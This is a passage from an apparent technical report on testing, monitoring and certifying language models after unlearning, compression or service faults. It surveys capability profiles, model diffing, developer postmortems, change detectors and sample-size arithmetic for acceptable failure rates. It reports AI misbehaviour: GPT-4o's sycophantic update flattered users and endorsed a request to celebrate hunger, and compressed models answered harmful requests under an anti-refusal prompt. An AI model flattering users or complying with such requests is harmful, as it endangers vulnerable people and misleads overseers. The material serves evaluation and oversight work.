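The researchers defined 18 capabilities, including working memory, planning and theory of mind (understanding what other people believe and want). They used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash to rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded these capabilities. The two models' ratings did not agree for two capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded others. They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six had similar profiles, strong in factual memory, language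 and social understanding and weak in planning actions and keeping track of objects.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to hospitality, each chose the five activities that mattered most in their work. For each activity they designed a "robot helper" by picking five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. (The study collected 539 responses and discarded 129 that failed quality checks. Most respondents came from an online panel.) A system's score for an activity is then a weighted average:

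> log suitability = sum of (weight of each capability × log of the system's level in it).

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The ranking hardly changed between activities, largely because employees gave high weights to the same few capabilities for almost every activity.

Prunty and colleagues stress that these weights measure how important a capability is, not how much of it a task demands. A job may depend heavily on language but need only simple language, or it may need spatial reasoning rarely but at a high level. The scores therefore rank systems without showing whether even the top-ranked one is capable enough for the job.

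This limit becomes more serious after damage, because a weighted average lets strengths make up for losses. Suppose planning carries a tenth of the weight for delivery bookings, and a change lowers the system's planning level by two points on the log scale, a more than sevenfold drop. The suitability score falls by only 0.2. The assistant could still rank first while being unable to cancel and rebook a delivery in the right order. The researchers' formula can be set to give weak capabilities more influence, but it still has no threshold.

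A technical result in the same study is more useful for comparing two versions of one model. The statistical model in the study predicts the chance of success from a system's capabilities and a constant. Raising every capability and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles. When each system had its own constant, the estimated overall level barely correlated with the true level (0.12). When all systems shared one constant, the correlation was 0.98. The correlation for the shape of the profile was 0.92 in both cases.

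An evaluator who profiled the reference model and the damaged model separately could therefore miss a loss that affected everything equally, because the constant would absorb it. Detecting such a loss requires analysing both versions together. The simulated answers came from the same statistical model used to analyse them, so the test shows that the calculation works but not whether real systems behave that way. The profiles also describe models without tools, whereas an agent that looks up each address needs less memory than the same model alone.

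### Predicting from a hundred answers

A full set of 16,000 questions is a lot to repeat after every update, but Zhou and colleagues found that a shortened version of their battery gave nearly the same profiles. An earlier study, *100 Instances Is All You Need* (2024), tried using far fewer questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tested a new model on a small reference set and gave the results to a general assessor trained on the answers of previously tested models. The newest model they used was the January 2024 version of GPT-4.

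On questions like those in its training data, the general assessor did about as well as one trained on the new model's answers to the whole set. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods tested. On unfamiliar kinds of question, predictions were worse and no method was clearly best.

ADeLe, which shares several authors with that study, partly addresses this weakness. Its scales have fixed meanings and each profile uses only one model's results, so adding new models to the comparison doesn't change either. *PredictaBoard* (2025), from some of the same researchers, scores a model and its assessor together by the share of requests they must reject to keep errors below a chosen limit. This is close to the decision an operator faces, but it counts all wrong answers as errors, harmful or not.

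The hundred-question shortcut is poorly suited to damaged models. A general assessor learns patterns from earlier models, such as that models that can handle difficult chemistry can usually handle easy chemistry too, and unlearning can break these patterns. A random set of 100 safety questions may also include none about peroxides.

### Holes in a smooth profile

The same problem affects capability profiles in general. They rely on the assumption that success falls smoothly as demand rises, and ADeLe partly imposes this smoothness by fitting an S-shaped curve anchored to an artificial point of zero success at demand level 20, which carries half the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to stabilize the estimate for an ordinary model. But unlearning can leave holes in a model's knowledge, and the questions that fall in those holes need not be harder than the ones around them.

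The assessor can fit relationships other than the S-shaped curve, but its only input for each question is 19 numbers. If "How long may an opened bottle of ether be stored?" has the same demands as the question about waste solvents, 3 in science and 1 in arithmetic, and the same values on everything else, both get the same forecast, even if the damaged model always answers one correctly and never the other. Many questions share a forecast because ADeLe's natural-science scale covers physics, biology and astronomy as well as chemistry. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the dimensions predict about as well as the full set. Much of the assessor's accuracy therefore probably comes from estimating a question's overall difficulty, which gives little help in finding a gap in one topic.

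A supporter of profiles can reply that the evaluator should refit the profile after the change and then look at the errors it still makes, topic by topic. For each question, the residual is

> residual = result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) − forecast chance of a pass.

If the forecasts are right, the residuals in a topic average close to zero. Suppose the firm asks 40 questions about peroxides, each with a forecast of 82%. The model should pass about 33, give or take two or three. If it passes only 12, the profile has missed a gap in the model's competence on peroxides.

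The evaluator should first compare the new answers with the old profile to see the whole change, then use the refitted profile to see how unevenly the loss is spread. If the model now always fails a tenth of the science questions at this level, its overall pass rate on them drops from 82% to about 74%. A refitted profile then forecasts 74% for all of them, which is too low for astronomy and far too high for ether. The reference model should answer the same questions, because the old profile may have been wrong about peroxides from the start.

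The check works only for topics with enough questions. With four peroxide questions instead of 40, a model with an 82% chance of passing each one would still pass at most one about 2% of the time. Among 100 topics of that size, it would score that low on about two by luck alone. A topic with no questions has no residuals, so the evaluator still has to guess which untested topics the model might fail.

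Apparently nobody has published a test of this reply on a deliberately damaged model. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could profile an open model, make it unlearn something, and check whether the residuals pointed to holes that a separate search had found. They could also add a dimension for a question's distance from the forget set, which the PreUnlearn predictor already uses to forecast collateral damage. Some of the damage that looks like a hole in the 18 dimensions might then appear as a gradual decline with distance. Damage that depends on a question's form, such as numbered instructions, would need its own dimension.

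### Comparing the model's internals

Capability profiles use only a model's answers. Researchers with access to the weights can also compare what happens inside the model before and after a change, a method called model diffing.

A model represents a text as thousands of numbers at each layer, few of which mean anything on their own. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite these numbers as a combination of *features*, patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable kind of text, such as legal clauses or organic chemistry. The combination is sparse, meaning that each text uses only a few of the many available features. To compare the model before and after a change, researchers train the network to learn one list of features from both versions. Features that appear strongly in one version and weakly in the other show where the change had an effect.

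*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses this technique to predict side effects. MNEME runs both versions on general text, such as web pages and chat logs, and looks for the features that changed most. The texts in which those features are strongest indicate which subjects the change may have affected. The method needs neither the forget set nor the fine-tuning data, which operators seldom see. The paper applies it to five language models after unlearning of hazardous knowledge, after harmless fine-tuning, and after training that caused emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit spreads to unrelated behaviour.

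The MNEME method identified the subjects affected by unlearning with 92% to 98% accuracy. But in the paper's table for the academic test MMLU-Pro, its recall was 63%, meaning it missed more than a third of the subjects that got worse.

High accuracy and low recall can occur together when few subjects are affected. Suppose a change damages eight subjects out of 100, and a detector flags five of these and nothing else. Its accuracy is 97%, but it misses three of the eight damaged subjects. A detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 92%.

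Because the detector misses about a third of damaged subjects, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a subject is undamaged. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the change damaged the model's knowledge of solvent storage, and that the detector has a recall of 63% and wrongly flags 5% of undamaged subjects. If it flags solvent storage, the chance of damage rises to 76%, which justifies suspending the task until someone has tested it. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 9%, which is still too high for any firm to let technicians rely on the model's storage advice. The detector may also miss the subjects that matter most, because a narrow loss might barely show up in general text that seldom mentions ether.

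MNEME's results for emergent misalignment are harder to use because the headline figure is 50% but the table gives 68.2%. If the task was a balanced choice between yes and no, 50% would be no better than chance, while 68.2% would be a modest success. OpenAI's work on persona features, which also compared models before and after fine-tuning, gives more reason for optimism about this kind of damage. It found a feature associated with toxic characters in text that could help predict whether a fine-tuned model would turn out misaligned. However, searching for one known pattern is easier than listing every side effect of a change, and a model could misbehave through a different mechanism.

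Diffing may also help show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If the features for a forbidden subject are as strong as before and only the answers have changed, the model probably still has the knowledge. Faded features are less conclusive, because the knowledge might be gone or the model might now represent it in a way that the list of features doesn't capture.

The chemicals firm cannot run any of this itself if it can access the model only through its supplier's service, because diffing needs the weights of both versions. It could ask the supplier for the list of flagged subjects and for the detector's recall on damage the supplier caused deliberately. The firm would test the flagged subjects first, then use most of its remaining tests on topics close to the forget set, whether or not the detector flagged them.

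## What degraded systems in service have shown

Sometimes a developer discovers the damage only after a system is in service and its users complain. The developer may then publish an account of what went wrong, and four such accounts are detailed enough to compare. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces worse answers from Claude to three faults in the software that serves it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) investigates complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains similar complaints about Claude Code.

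| Fault | Share affected | What got worse | Time from release to first fix | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not stated | Personal advice, emotional conversations | 3 days | New instructions to the model, then full rollback |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, 16% in the worst hour | Not stated by task | 30 days | Corrected routing |
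| Claude producing unlikely tokens, August 2025 | Not stated | Foreign characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 8 days | Rollback |
| Claude dropping the likeliest token, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated by task | 10 days, longer for some models | Rollback |
| Codex switching language in mid-answer, 2025 | Under 0.25% of sessions | Final answers | Not stated | Fix announced |
| Lower reasoning setting in Claude Code, March 2026 | Not stated | Coding | 34 days | Reversed |
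| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Resumed coding sessions | 15 days | Corrected |
| Length limit on Claude Code's replies, April 2026 | Not stated | Coding | 4 days | Reversed |

Of these faults, only the GPT-4o update changed a model's weights. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the updated model wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who requested them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

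A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users. About 30% of Claude Code users during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic explains that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while their colleagues noticed nothing.

### Why the developers' tests missed the damage

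All these systems had passed tests before release. Some of the faults were too rare to show up in a score. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 test questions through its live service while 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers. If half of the eight misrouted questions get spoiled answers, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points, a drop that ordinary variation between runs would hide. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

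Other faults appeared only under conditions that the tests left out. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to save money and time. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the record of why it had chosen its course. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic's own staff were using a somewhat different version, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

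The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in the final reply. It had also gone through weeks of internal testing without any measured loss, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. For the reasoning setting, the internal tests did show slightly lower performance, and Anthropic judged the loss worth the shorter waiting times. It told users about the change, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default.

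OpenAI's tests of an update to GPT-4o missed the model's tendency to flatter users. The company had no pre-release evaluation for flattery, and when it tried the new version on a small group of users, they liked it, as people tend to like agreement. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. The flattery became clear about two days after the rollout.

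Claude's serving faults took much longer to recognise. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal feedback and opened its investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

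### What users heard while the faults were live

During such an incident, an operator most needs to know which tasks can safely continue. In these four cases, no developer specified these tasks while the fault was active. The accounts describe no attempt to withdraw particular tasks until engineers found the cause. This finding rests on only four published cases, and developers may have told individual customers more.

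One of Anthropic's notices about the 2025 faults, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave the start and end of a 56.5-hour problem with Claude Opus 4.1 and listed symptoms such as malformed responses and trouble with tool calls. Such a list helps users recognise a bad answer, but it also included "lower intelligence", which could apply to any task. Early statements about which models a fault affects can also be incomplete. Anthropic added the older Opus 3 to the affected models in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than two weeks after the release that caused the fault. A customer who had switched to Opus 3 for safety would still have been using an affected model.

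Notices about some shorter incidents came closer to an answer. Structured outputs are replies that the service forces into a fixed format so that other software can read them. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for API requests involving structured outputs* (2026) named the affected requests during the fault, without making clear whether their quality or only their speed had suffered. In April, structured outputs with certain format rules lost quality for almost ten hours. Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026), that requests without structured outputs were unaffected. With that information during the fault, the chemicals firm could have stopped delivery bookings, which fill in a form, and continued with contract summaries in free text, but Anthropic posted the notice more than 19 hours after the fault had ended.

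Visible faults are easier to handle. When requests to one OpenAI model were returning errors in July 2026, GitHub (2026) told users that choosing another model would avoid the disruption. Anyone can confirm within seconds that another model returns no errors, but confirming that it gives sound advice on solvents takes test questions and someone who knows the answers.

Of the four accounts, the advice in OpenAI's Codex report comes closest to a condition of use. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary, so it told users to keep conversations short and start new ones when possible. However, it did not give a maximum length or an error rate for conversations under that length.

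A developer that does not yet know the cause of a fault cannot work out from the fault which tasks are still safe, but it can test them. If it runs fresh tests of each task family on the live service and contract summaries still pass, it has some evidence for continuing with them, whatever is wrong elsewhere. The evidence is weaker if the fault comes and goes, because the tests may miss it.

### What records from service add to experiments

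Real use has exposed combinations of faults that testers would be unlikely to inject. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but it had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that prepares the model's calculations for the chips. Whether an answer suffered depended on details such as how many requests the chips were processing together and which operations ran before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Most of the tool-fault experiments described earlier broke one known part at a time, which would not have produced this behaviour.

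Records from service also show tasks that a developer did not plan for. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare use could involve many people.

Users can find faults that the developer's own search misses. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the software engineer John Fitch describes a fault that shipped with Codex on 1 October 2025 and was still present when OpenAI published its investigation at the end of that month. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after its release. Commands that Codex launched did not receive all of the user's system settings, and the software fell back to other behaviour without an error message. Fitch explains that this happened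 only in release versions and on certain set-ups, so a developer testing on its own machines could easily have missed it. This is Fitch's own account, but it links to the public bug report and the fix.

Some users keep records good enough to measure a change. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, analysed nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. According to AI Signal's (2026) summary, the agent later read code before editing it only a third as often, rewrote whole files twice as often, and began abandoning tasks, which it had not done before. These measures describe how the agent works, so they can reveal damage before a final score does. But her logs contain no control group, so harder projects over the same months might have caused some of the difference.

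In every case in this section, the effect of the fault is hard to isolate because users, tasks and software all change while it is live, and nobody runs the healthy version on the same requests. For instance, OpenAI noticed that people were connecting more tools to Codex, which its tests suggested could itself make results worse. It tried to separate the possible causes with statistical models that related the share of users who kept using Codex each hour to the hardware, software version, time of day and other features. These models supported a finding from direct tests that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware. Without the direct tests, differences in who used the older hardware might have explained the result.

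Complaints also depend on what users expect. The forum post *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* admits that its impression is subjective and lacks solid evidence, and in another thread, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a user replies that quality has not dropped at all. Outside benchmarks do not always show whether a model has declined. *Claude Regressions*, a second-hand summary, cites a fall from 57% to 55% in one tracker's average as a sign of decline. If attempts are independent, a tracker would need nearly 10,000 before the suspected decline and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small. Repeating the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a two-point fall in a small daily test is still weak evidence of decline.

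The public record is also selective, because developers choose which incidents to explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was sharing more technical detail than usual. In April 2026, nine days before Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code faults, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had declined to answer specific questions on the record, although the head of Claude Code had publicly explained the lower reasoning setting. When two bugs degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex the following month, OpenAI acknowledged them in a post on X, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Small faults that nobody noticed leave no record, so these cases cannot show how often deployed systems degrade.

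The four accounts also do not give the rate of harm for any fault. They give the share of requests or sessions affected for two faults, but the chemicals firm could not use the accounts to work out how much such a fault adds to its overall rate of harmful failure.

### Monitoring that would fill the gaps

To keep better records, the firm would need to continue testing after approval. It could prepare a fixed set of tasks for each of its four jobs and run them every week through the same product, settings and tools that its staff use. If it had tested only the supplier's API, the interface through which other software calls the model, it would have missed all three Claude Code faults, which Anthropic found did not affect the API. Some tests should also reproduce awkward conditions, such as a session that resumes after a two-hour break.

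The firm should spread the tests over many separate conversations and different times of day. If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations and persists throughout each one, the firm needs to test about 370 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A customer of that size will therefore miss many rare faults, and only the supplier has enough traffic to look for them properly. Anthropic promised in September 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Its evaluations still initially missed the faults of spring 2026, so continuous testing helps only with the products and conditions it includes.

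The firm also needs a baseline for each result. It can store the system's answers from the day it approved the system and compare new answers with them item by item, as it would after fine-tuning. If the supplier still offers the approved version, the firm can run it alongside the current one to see whether the tests or tools have changed instead of the model. But both versions may run on the same faulty servers. One of the 2025 faults affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 together. Stored answers would have revealed the decline even if a comparison between the live models showed no difference.

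Weekly test results should also be kept separate for each task family, because a total can hide damage to one job. If harmful failures rise only in delivery bookings, the firm can stop the system from making bookings and has no new reason to stop its other tasks.

Testing four jobs every week costs money and could miss a fault that lasts only a few days. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that detect whether a served model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities that the service reports for it. The researchers applied it every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where providers serve a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. "Pervasive" is a strong word for this result,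 because the other 160 endpoints showed no suspected change and the researchers had no independent record to check the alarms against. Still, a served model sometimes changes while its name stays the same.

Many services do not reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by searching for prompts on which the model's two likeliest next tokens are nearly tied. A tiny change in the model can then change which token it usually produces, just as compression can change an answer that led by a narrow margin. The method repeats these prompts and compares how often each token appears. In laboratory tests, it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output. A related paper, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), proposes a low-cost test for customers who buy access through a reseller and want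 to check that they are getting the model they paid for.

Frequent checks create many chances for a false alarm. If the firm ran an ordinary statistical test every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 79% chance of at least one in a month. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which repeats one fixed set of prompts on every model, uses *e-values* to avoid this. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed and tends to be larger if something has. In the standard method, the monitor multiplies the e-values from successive checks:

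> evidence after n checks = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ.

If the model never changes, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the monitor runs. The firm can therefore check the product every hour and act as soon as it reaches 20.

These detectors show that something changed, but not whether the change harmed any tasks or which ones. A new version may be better at all of the firm's tasks. When a detector raises an alarm, the firm should run its full set of tests early. It should also keep the weekly tests, because these detectors can miss a rare fault or one outside the model.

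The chemicals firm should also test its monitor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends making a model fail on purpose and checking that the monitor detects the failure. The firm could run its weekly tests once with a weaker model and once with the booking tool returning old addresses, without telling the person who reads the results. If that person approves both runs as normal, the earlier reports of normal service are not good evidence that nothing was wrong.

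## From test results to a written envelope

After testing its four jobs, the firm must use the counts of harmful failures to decide which jobs to permit. Zero failures in 50 tests does not show that a system never fails, and two in 600 may still be too many. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that evaluators set the tolerable failure rate before the test. If the upper bound on the measured rate exceeds it, the claim stays unresolved, and the test has not shown the job to be safe. A firm that set the limit after seeing a bound of 1.4% could easily convince itself that 1.5% was always tolerable. R-BED as a whole is an untested proposal, but setting the limit in advance is ordinary statistical practice.

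### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a system fails harmfully on a share p of the instances in a task family. One randomly chosen test is then free of harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests are all free of harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a clean run would be unlikely. The evaluator rules out every rate at which it would happen at most 5% of the time:

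> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so the firm needs 299 clean tests. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which is why the 3/n shortcut used earlier works. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

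The 95% means that a system with a true harm rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a system that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test. For rare harms, a clean result may be only weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean tests multiply the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

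A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one harmful failure in 299 tests. A plan of 628 tests that allows up to two failures gives the same protection against bad systems and rejects this good one less than 3% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose failure rate is about half the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing with a 1% limit, such a system needs about 1,940 tests, with up to 12 failures allowed.

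The firm must choose its test plan beforehand. If it runs 299 tests, sees a failure and decides to continue to 628, it gives a bad system an extra chance to pass. Repeated attempts have the same effect. If a supplier submits five versions in turn, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes a 299-test plan is about 23%. The supplier might also tune a version on the questions that its predecessor failed. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises this possibility for classifiers in general. The firm should therefore use new questions for each attempt and record the failed attempts.

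### Testing forty families at once

Suppose a larger firm tests 40 task families, each with a 5% chance of a wrong pass. If every family had a true rate of exactly 1%, about two would enter the envelope by luck, and the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the errors are related. Forty tests with an error of 0.05/40 = 0.00125 each therefore have a combined error of at most 5%. Each family now needs

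> n ≥ ln 0.00125 ÷ ln 0.99 = 665.1,

or 666 clean tests, and all 40 need 26,640. Without the correction, they would need 11,960. At five minutes per answer, checking 26,640 answers takes 2,220 hours, more than a working year for one person. Nor would good systems find the test easy. A family with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 51% chance of 666 clean tests, so a plan of this size should allow a few failures.

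The firm needs the correction if a manager signs the whole list and wants to be 95% confident that it contains no wrong entry. A buyer who uses only contract summaries cares about the bound for that family, which doesn't need the correction. The firm can divide the 5% unequally, giving the most dangerous families a smaller share and testing them more.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

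After an update, a supplier may report that the new model's failure rate does not differ significantly from the old one's. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data provide strong enough evidence against this, and a small test seldom does, even if the failure rate has changed.

Suppose the firm gives the same 300 questions to both versions. The reference model fails harmfully on three and the new model on six. Both fail on one of these questions, only the reference model fails on two, and only the new model fails on five. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, compares the two with the five and gives a p-value of 0.45, which is far from significant. Yet the number of harmful failures has doubled, and the data are compatible with a rise of roughly 2.4 percentage points in the harmful failure rate.

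A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first states a margin, the largest rise that would be acceptable, and then concludes that the new model is no worse only if the upper confidence bound on the rise is below the margin. With a margin of one point, the example fails because its bound is 2.4 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a comparison:

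> n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d ÷ m)²,

where m is the margin and d is the share of questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Here d is 7/300, so a one-point margin needs about 1,440 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple that. The formula gives an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equally good. (Singh uses it for two-sided equivalence, which also requires showing that the new model is not better by more than the margin. For that purpose, the chance is nearer 60%.)

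Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none of which stated a margin in advance. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons, 69% of those involving older community models and 78% of those from a more recent vendor were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points. Medicine had the same problem. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s on supposedly equivalent treatments, in which 67% of the reports claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

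*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied a margin to safe behaviour in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts per token. With fewer experts, one model answered 18.4 percentage points more of the harmful requests under a prompt designed to prevent refusals, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. *SafeStart*'s repair uses the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer. On 889 new requests, the repaired models still answered 0.6 to 2.6 points more of the harmful requests than the originals did. Two of the three models passed with a margin of three points. The third model's rise was also below three points, so it presumably failed because the confidence bound on that rise was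 three points or more.

A non-inferiority result does not show whether the reference model was safe enough. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of five updates may be one point worse than the version before it, the last may be five points worse than the version the firm approved, so the firm should always compare with the approved version. For the firm's own jobs, a direct test against a 1% limit fits the definition more closely and needs 299 clean answers instead of 1,440 pairs. The non-inferiority comparison is more useful to a supplier, who cannot know what rate each customer tolerates.

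### When the arithmetic does not apply

All these calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from real use and that the scorer recognises every harmful failure.

**Related test items.** A language model asked for 300 test contracts may write 30 and vary the names in each. If the assistant summarises one variant correctly, it will probably get the others right too, so the 300 results contain less information than they seem to. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

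> effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of variants per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten variants and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 tests are worth about 158, and the upper bound for a clean result rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers models that represent the correlation directly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) instead works out the least confidence that an assessor can justify when runs may be correlated.

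*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses another method, which resamples whole groups of related items to see how much the result varies. This doesn't work when a test has no failures, because every resample of the 300 harmless answers also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The simplest remedy is to draw 300 separate contracts from the firm's files.

**Judge error.** If a judge model misses some harmful failures, fewer flagged answers are tolerable. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit accordingly:

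> adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × original limit.

If a judge catches 80% of harmful failures and never raises a false alarm, a 1% limit on harmful failures becomes a 0.8% limit on flagged answers, and the firm needs 373 unflagged answers instead of 299. If the judge also flags 2% of harmless answers, it will flag 2% of a perfect system's answers and 2.8% of the answers from a system at the limit, and telling the two systems apart takes thousands of tests. A person should therefore check every flagged answer to rule out false alarms.

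The firm also has to estimate the catch rate, but a good system may produce no harmful failures to estimate it from. If so, a chemist can write some wrong answers and mix them in. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

Judge error also makes damage look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, its accuracy as measured by this judge would fall from 84% to 60%. A damaged model could therefore pass a non-inferiority test because of the judge's errors.

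The same model's failure rate changes with the mix of tasks it is given, so a test whose mix differs from real use can give the wrong rate. Engineers use the term *operational profile* for how often a system receives each kind of input in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to the mix of tasks given to a language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest like the second, accuracy would be 84%. With the opposite mix, it would be 62%.

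A perfect test score can hide failures on tasks that are rarer in the tests than in real work. Suppose 30 of the 300 test contracts are long, but half of the firm's real contracts are. The assistant could fail on 9% of long contracts and still have a 6% chance of getting all 30 right. If it made no errors on the other contracts, its overall failure rate in service would be 4.5%. The firm should draw its tests from recent logs or weight the results to match them, and allow for uncertainty in the weights. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a method that gives each share a range instead of a single value. If two of 200 logged safety questions concern peroxides, a common version of this method puts their share between 1% and 2%.

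A random sample also contains few cases near the edge of the permitted conditions, such as contracts of 38 or 39 pages when the limit is 40. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes concentrating tests near and beyond such limits to find where performance starts to fail. The firm should report the results of these tests separately because they do not estimate the average rate in use.

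### The firm's results

Suppose the firm sets a limit of 1%, stricter than in some earlier examples, for contract summaries, delivery bookings and database queries, and a limit of 0.1% for laboratory-safety answers. It draws the tests for the first three tasks from recent logs, and people check every result. All the numbers are invented.

| Job | Harmful failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Decision |
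|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 1% | Stays |
| Delivery bookings | 2 of 600 | 0.33% | 1.05% | 1% | Suspended |
| Safety answers near the forget set | 9 of 100 | 9% | 15% | 0.1% | Withdrawn |
| Other safety answers | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 0.1% | Withdrawn |
| Database queries after an analyst's review | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 1% | Stays, with review |

Contract summaries pass narrowly. The 95% confidence level applies to each job separately. If the firm wanted 95% confidence in all four jobs together, each job would need 437 clean tests, and the summaries would fail with a bound of 1.45%.

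The bound for delivery bookings is the failure rate at which 600 bookings would produce two or fewer failures only 5% of the time. The observed rate is a third of the 1% limit, so the assistant may well be good enough, but the test does not show this because the bound is above 1%. Another 28 bookings without a failure would bring the bound below 1%, but the firm should not extend the test unless its plan had specified 628 bookings from the start. It could instead require users to enter a site code, which might remove the cause of both failures, and run a fresh test under that condition.

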